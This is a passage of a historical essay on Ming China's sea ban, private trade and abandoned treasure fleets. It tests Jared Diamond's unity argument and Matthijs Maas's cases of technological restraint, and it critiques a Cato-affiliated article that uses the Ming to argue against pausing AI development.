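When a new emperor came to the throne in 1567, the court let Chinese merchants go abroad under a permit system. The trade went mainly through Zhangzhou's seaport, Yuegang (Moon Harbour), which had long handled much of the smuggling. Earlier attempts to raise the port's administrative status had failed because factions at court fought over who would control the revenue. Trade with Japan remained illegal, and foreigners could still land only on tribute missions, except for the Portuguese, whom the Ming had allowed to live at Macao since 1557.

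Lim argues in *From Haijin to Kaihai* that the court moved step by step towards limited private trade as it dealt with the piracy, and accepted the situation on its own terms. The usual interpretation is that the state gave in to the coastal population. The decrees Siu lists give Lim some support, because in 1556, 1558 and 1560, while the raids continued, the court confirmed that coastal people could fish and ship goods along the coast. But the situation the court accepted had largely been created by people who had ignored its law for a century, so her view may differ less from the usual one than it seems to.

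The permits did not control much either. The government issued sixteen a year for Luzon, the island where Manila stands, but Spanish records show far more Chinese ships arriving there. Scores of Chinese ships also went to Nagasaki, for which the government issued no permits.

### Did China turn its back on the sea?

Zurndorfer reviews two decades of work disputing the older view that the period after Zheng He was one of withdrawal, and the case is convincing for private shipping. In the fifteenth century, despite the ban, Chinese merchants continued to sail a western route from Guangzhou towards the Malay peninsula and Java, and an eastern one from Quanzhou to the Ryukyu Islands, the Philippines and Borneo. Ryukyu's tribute missions provided excellent cover for private trade. Until 1435 the Ming supplied the island kingdom with ships and sailors, and afterwards its people built ships in Fujian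 and hired Chinese crews. They carried Chinese goods as far as Malacca.

The ban may have strengthened Chinese trade overseas. The historian Wang Gungwu argues that merchants who could not safely come home stayed abroad and formed permanent communities. Knowledge of the routes also survived. A Chinese pilot's guide that reached Oxford in 1639, and probably derives from one printed in 1537, gives compass bearings as far as the mouth of the Persian Gulf.

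After 1567 the trade was very large. Zurndorfer cites an estimate that more than 8.5 million taels of silver entered China through Manila in 1597, over twice the state's tax revenue. She gives the weight as nearly 35 tonnes, but 8.5 million taels would weigh about 320 tonnes, so one of the numbers must be wrong by a factor of nine or ten. Even the smaller quantity, a little over 900,000 taels, would have equalled about a third of the revenue.

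Schottenhammer (2015), in *Seafaring, Trade, and Knowledge Transfer*, calls the early Ming policy a kind of iron curtain, but thinks it was only partly a break with the trading past, because local practice differed from official ideology. This seems fair, but trade that survived by bribery was still not free. Nobody knows how much more merchants would have shipped without the risk of execution, and the growth after 1567 does not prove that the earlier ban did no harm.

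The older story holds up better for the state's own ships, because no later Ming government assembled a fleet that could take an army to the Indian Ocean and keep it there. The late Ming navy was still strong on China's own coast and in nearby waters, where it operated. A typical Fujian warship of the late sixteenth century carried a heavy cannon, a mortar, six long-range guns called culverins and three lighter pieces, and outclassed any Japanese ship. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, the Ming sent over 100,000 men and had the advantage at sea.

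Part of the reason was that the court still relied mainly on farmland for income and built no institutions to draw steady revenue from overseas trade. In the 1590s the Wanli emperor sent eunuchs to demand silver from merchants and landowners, and then to supervise the major ports. The scholar-officials opposed him over this much as their predecessors had opposed Yongle.

The state had also lost interest in using force far from home. Yongle had threatened Java over 170 deaths, but when the Spanish killed some 20,000 Chinese in Manila in 1603, the Ming did not retaliate. The dead were private emigrants, whom officials regarded with suspicion, so the court may not have wanted to avenge them even if it could. Nearer home, the court increasingly relied on privately owned ships. By the late 1620s the most powerful man on the Fujian coast was Zheng Zhilong, a former pirate with a trading fleet,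 and the court made him its "Patrolling Admiral".

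## The contrast with Europe and the use of the case in arguments about AI

Vasco da Gama reached Calicut with a handful of Portuguese ships in 1498, sixty-five years after the last treasure fleet came home. By 1511 Portugal had taken Malacca, where Zheng He's fleets had kept a depot. Historians have long asked why Europeans built seaborne empires in these waters when the Ming had sailed there earlier with far more men. A popular answer is the unity argument, which holds that one decision can end a technology across a politically unified region but not across a divided one.

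### The unity argument

The geographer Jared Diamond made the argument briefly at the end of *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), his book on why some continents conquered others. Diamond (2000), in *How to Organize a Rich and Successful Group*, the text of a talk, gives the reasoning behind it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Every society sometimes drops a useful technology for a bad reason, such as a fashion or a quarrel between factions.
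2. If the society has competing neighbours, the loss is usually temporary. Either neighbours who kept the technology defeat it, or it sees its mistake and copies them.
3. A society with no such neighbours can lose the technology for good.
4. China had one government, so when the court gave up its fleets, no other Chinese ruler could carry on with them. Europe had many governments, and none of them could stop ocean voyages everywhere.

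Diamond's evidence for Europe is Columbus, an Italian who was refused ships in Italy, France, Portugal and Spain before the Spanish king and queen gave him three. After he succeeded, eleven European countries competed for colonies. Diamond explains the difference by geography. Europe has large peninsulas and islands, and mountain ranges that divide it, while China has a smooth coast and two great rivers that canals could easily join. He therefore describes China as "a virtual gigantic island", whose court could make mistakes that nobody nearby would correct.

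Diamond also uses a real island country, Japan, as an example. Guns arrived there around 1543 and spread quickly, but the samurai disliked a weapon that let peasants shoot them, so they restricted its manufacture to a few workshops. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, controlled gunmaking tightly, but lords kept guns in their armouries and villagers used them to protect crops from animals. Diamond therefore overstates the change when he says that Japan had no guns left when the American commander Matthew Perry arrived. Andrade (2011), in *An Accelerating Divergence?*, makes the safer claim that Tokugawa unification stopped military innovation.

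The economic historian Joel Mokyr adds in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe's thinkers belonged to a community of scholars who wrote to one another across borders, so an idea that survived in one country could spread to the others. Without this exchange, being able to escape a hostile ruler by crossing a border would have helped them much less. Diamond seems to agree, since he credits competition between states "that had free communication between them".

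### Testing the argument

Diamond gets the Chinese half of the story partly wrong. He writes that a new emperor decided in 1432 that the ships were a waste of money and ordered the shipyards dismantled. No emperor came to the throne that year, and the seventh fleet was still at sea. By then the court had also restarted the voyages twice without pressure from any rival at sea, so a single government could evidently reverse such a decision. The stop of 1435 lasted because officials then dismantled the fleet. Diamond is still right that nobody else in China could have sent a fleet in the meantime.

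Columbus's story is weaker evidence for the advantage of having several rulers to ask than it seems, because the Spanish court that paid for his voyage had refused him before. He depended at least as much on rulers being willing to change their minds. Competition probably helped, since a Portuguese captain had rounded the southern tip of Africa in 1488 and the Spanish court had reason to worry about falling behind.

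Columbus also asked for very little. Many European rulers could afford three small ships, but only a government with the Ming's reach could send out a treasure fleet. China's unity let one court stop the treasure fleets, but it had also made them possible. Diamond could reply that China's innovations came mainly when its unity broke down, as he claims elsewhere in the talk. This may be true of inventions, but the treasure fleets relied mostly on known techniques and were distinctive for their scale.

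The arrival of the Portuguese offers a better test of whether isolation was the main reason China's loss lasted. If it was, the loss should have ended once Europeans were sailing along the Chinese coast. The Ming copied Portuguese guns. According to Andrade, the emperor set up a special board to study them, produce them and train soldiers in their use. The court could see what its rivals had and copied what it wanted, but it never built another long-range fleet.

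The rulers' potential gains from the sea therefore matter at least as much as the number of rulers. Portugal was a small kingdom, and its king could add a great deal to his income by buying pepper in India and selling it in Europe. The Ming emperor taxed the farmland of an enormous empire, and his most dangerous enemies were on the steppe. In his earlier work, Andrade explained the Dutch and Spanish colonies in East Asia in much the same way. He argued that China, Korea and Japan had little interest in projecting power by sea, and either gave their overseas merchants no support or forbade them to trade.

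In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that competition alone cannot explain why Europeans took gunpowder weapons further than anyone else, because other parts of Eurasia had competing rulers too. He models war as a tournament in which rulers spend money to win a prize, and people learn to improve a technology by using it. In this model, rulers advance a technology only if the prize is worth the expense and the technology suits the enemies they face. A Ming emperor had no comparable prize to win at sea after 1433, and ships were useless against Mongol cavalry.

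India is a difficult case for Diamond's theory because, he says, it was even more fragmented than Europe but less innovative. He concludes that an intermediate degree of fragmentation is best. He may be right, but he offers no way to measure fragmentation that would tell us beforehand which region has the right amount, so almost any result could fit the theory. The incentives Hoffman describes can at least be checked against what rulers earned and whom they fought.

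Even if it is correct, the unity argument applies only within a region. The Ming could stop their own fleets but not Portugal's, and their law did not even keep their own merchants at home.

### What China lost at sea

The harm to China from giving up naval power is hard to measure, partly because it took so long to appear. In 1521 and 1522, Ming coastal forces defeated Portuguese squadrons near Guangzhou. A much larger test came in 1661, when Koxinga, the son of the pirate-turned-admiral Zheng Zhilong, attacked the Dutch colony on Taiwan. Koxinga ruled a breakaway government on the south China coast that drew much of its revenue from seaborne trade. He won the war. Andrade, who once thought the victory was easy, decided after studying the sources more closely that the Dutch had nearly held the island and might have kept it with a better strategy.

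The Dutch had no advantage in drill or cannon. Chinese soldiers had practised volley fire, in which rows of gunners take turns to shoot and reload, since the 1380s, two centuries before the Dutch. Koxinga's men were armed mainly with bows and long-handled blades, but they routed the Dutch musketeers in both set battles of the war. The Dutch commander admitted that the Chinese gunners were far better than his own.

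A Dutch warship could carry thirty or more cannons, while a typical war junk carried eight to ten. Before a battle in 1663, Chinese commanders with more than a hundred ships told a Dutch admiral with fifteen, "We cannot with our ships fight against your ships." A Spanish missionary who saw a battle between fleets of about these sizes reported that even the smallest Dutch vessel had thirty-six heavy guns. The Dutch advantage came from putting many heavy guns into a few very strong hulls rather than from greater total firepower, since on these figures the Dutch had at least 540 guns and the Chinese probably had 800 or more.

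Gun counts can mislead, however. *Global History and the Measures of Early Modern Technology* (2025) criticises attempts to rank regions by the productivity of their weapons, because people used firearms differently in different places. Koxinga's small oared "sand boats" repeatedly outmanoeuvred the Dutch in shallow water, and junks could outrun Dutch ships downwind.

Dutch ships were also better at sailing into the wind. Koxinga timed his invasion so that the monsoon would keep the Dutch from sending south for help, but a small, fast ship reached Java anyway, and a relief fleet arrived about three months later. The Dutch fortress did him even more harm. Its angled bastions let the defenders fire along the walls at attackers, and his first assault ended in a slaughter. He needed nine months to take the fortress, with help from a German deserter who designed his siegeworks, and by then hunger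 and disease may have killed half his army.

The difficulty Chinese ships had sailing into the wind is only loosely connected to the end of the treasure fleets. Andrade attributes the Dutch skill with contrary winds to the Atlantic, where sailors had to cope with complicated winds and currents. Sailors in Asia could go out with one monsoon and return with the next. Zheng He's fleets had sailed that way too, so another century of such voyages might not have produced ships that could sail into the wind. However, the maritime archaeologist Hans Van Tilburg told Andrade that the flat hulls of Ming ships were probably worse for sailing into the wind than the V-shaped hulls of earlier Chinese ships, although he added that the question needs more research.

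The gap in gunnery has a similar explanation. Europeans developed their gun-carrying ships by fighting one another, while the treasure fleets had no equal at sea to learn from. If the Ming had kept the fleets going, they would have met the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean after 1498 and would probably have had to adapt. This is guesswork, but it suggests that the Ming mainly gave up a chance to learn, rather than any particular technology.

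The Ming could also have bought much of what they lacked. The historian Cossart argues that naval artillery moved between Europe and Asia from 1500 to 1750 through a market for naval resources and services, and that historians pay too much attention to what each state could make for itself. Koxinga may have used some cannons from Portuguese Macao. A state that stops developing a technology can often buy it from others if they are willing to sell, though it will then depend on them for it.

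None of this brought down the Ming dynasty. Rebels took Beijing in 1644, and the Manchus, who replaced them and founded the Qing dynasty, came overland from the northeast. The Ming did lose influence abroad, and with it the means to protect a client such as Malacca. China's great defeat at sea came in the Opium War of 1839–42, some four centuries after the last treasure fleet, against a British force that included steamships. So much else had changed by then, above all the industrialisation of Britain, that the decisions of the 1430s can explain only a small part of that defeat.

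### Maas on paths not taken

The unity argument gives little hope for restraint in a divided world, since somebody will always carry on. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by Matthijs Maas, argues that states and inventors have held back more often than people think. Maas, who worked on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says we undercount these cases because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget machines that nobody built. When people do remember an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked.

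Maas lists six kinds of cause for long delays in technology:

- Nobody noticed an easy improvement. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
- Inventors were unsure of the law. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
- Local tastes ran against it. Maas says that American buyers turned from electric cars to petrol partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine.
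- A government forbade it. His example is a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa.
- Politicians or officials fought among themselves, as they did over India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles.
- Earlier choices had drawn money and attention elsewhere. Computer hardware that suited other methods may have held back neural networks, the basis of modern AI, by decades.

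He adds cases in which governments deliberately gave up something they had planned or begun. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started never produced a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust", and the ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller designed was never built.

The Verfassungsblog essay does not mention the Ming fleets. Its example of a ban imposed from above is Japan's ban on guns, which is a weaker example than it looks because Japan kept many of them. In online comments, Maas describes a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, each rated for how strong the restraint was and how well the case transfers to advanced AI. He calls these ratings subjective and says many of the cases need much more work.

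In Maas's terms, the sea ban would count as a government prohibition, and the end of the treasure fleets mostly as a result of official infighting, with cost as a further motive. He thinks restraint was easier in the past when a single institution owned the technology. This was true of the fleets. The palace ran the voyages, so the officials who took control of its money could end them. He thinks restraint was also easier when the public disliked the technology, and when developing it was slow and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way. He finds all of these conditions absent or weaker in AI, which also lacks many of the features that have made it possible for states to agree on bans. He concludes that the history should temper pessimism but doesn't offer a reliable plan.

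### Do such cases count?

When Maas reposted the essay on a discussion forum, a reader objected that some of his cases might have ordinary technical or economic explanations. The reader doubted that masculinity had much to do with the fate of electric cars, since batteries could not match petrol engines until very recently. Another reader replied that the causes were hard to separate, since people thought of electric cars as feminine partly because of their short range. The first reader has the stronger argument. If an abandoned technology was worse than the alternative, its fate is weak evidence about whether people can give up a good one.

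Seven voyages showed that the Ming fleets worked, which answers half of this objection. The economic half is more serious. If the fleets cost far more than they earned, the court gave them up because of the expense, and the case is an ordinary cancelled project rather than an example of technological restraint.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* seeks to collect historical cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The treasure fleets fail this test on cost, because the money the critics wanted to save was the state's own. The complaint about dead soldiers and sailors, which a later writer attributed to Liu Daxia, comes closest to passing, since he was not one of the people at risk. But it dates from decades after the voyages ended.

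Another objection is that a fifteenth-century monarchy is too unlike the modern world to teach us anything. Maas responds to this in a later essay, *No True Scotland*. The title plays on the "no true Scotsman" fallacy of redefining a group to exclude awkward members. He considers several criteria for counting a society as properly technological, such as monuments, great art, good treatment of its people, or the ability to survive shocks, and finds none of them defensible.

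He takes most seriously the view that only societies on the way to the Industrial Revolution matter. He replies that historians disagree about what caused it, and that different causes, such as cheap coal or printing, would make different earlier technologies essential. He also suggests that slower societies may be better places to study a single invention, because the next one does not arrive so soon and confuse the results. He would therefore include premodern cases and weigh each on its merits, while accepting that recent ones can usually teach us more.

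This is a reasonable defence of looking at Ming China, which would count anyway under most of the criteria Maas discusses. It is less help in deciding how much weight the case deserves, and Maas himself says that his rule is not a guide to interpreting the cases it includes.

### The Ming as a warning against pausing AI

Human Progress, a website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has used the Ming to argue against pausing AI development. Its article responded to a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In its account, the Ming reacted to Mongol rule by choosing stability over innovation. They banned private sea trade, jailed merchants and burned Zheng He's fleet, and China stagnated while Europeans used the naval technology it had repressed. Human Progress warns that a pause in AI could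 likewise set the United States back for decades.

Much of this history is wrong. The popular story of the burning has no good evidence behind it, and the sea ban began before the voyages. Yongle enforced the ban and also sent most of the fleets, so a general hostility to seafaring can't explain both policies. The research that Zurndorfer reviews shows that private trade didn't stagnate for long either.

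The comparison with a pause is also weak because the letter asked for six months, while the sea ban lasted almost two centuries and the treasure fleets never returned. One could defend the article by arguing that temporary measures tend to become permanent. The suspension of 1435 does look like an example, but those of 1421 and 1424 did not last.

The article's argument about rivals is stronger. The Ming could not stop Europeans from improving their ships, and an American pause would not by itself stop anyone in China from training a model. If the main danger is falling behind, this is a reason not to pause alone. But someone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic whoever builds it would conclude that the rivals have to stop together. The article hardly considers that possibility, because it treats the risks of AI mainly as disruption to existing stability.

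Today's competition in AI looks more like fifteenth-century Europe than like Ming China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and Chinese companies make the best models whose weights anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. An engineer whose employer refuses a project can take it to a competitor, much as Columbus did, and no single government has authority over all the companies. The American and Chinese governments have at least discussed limits. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).
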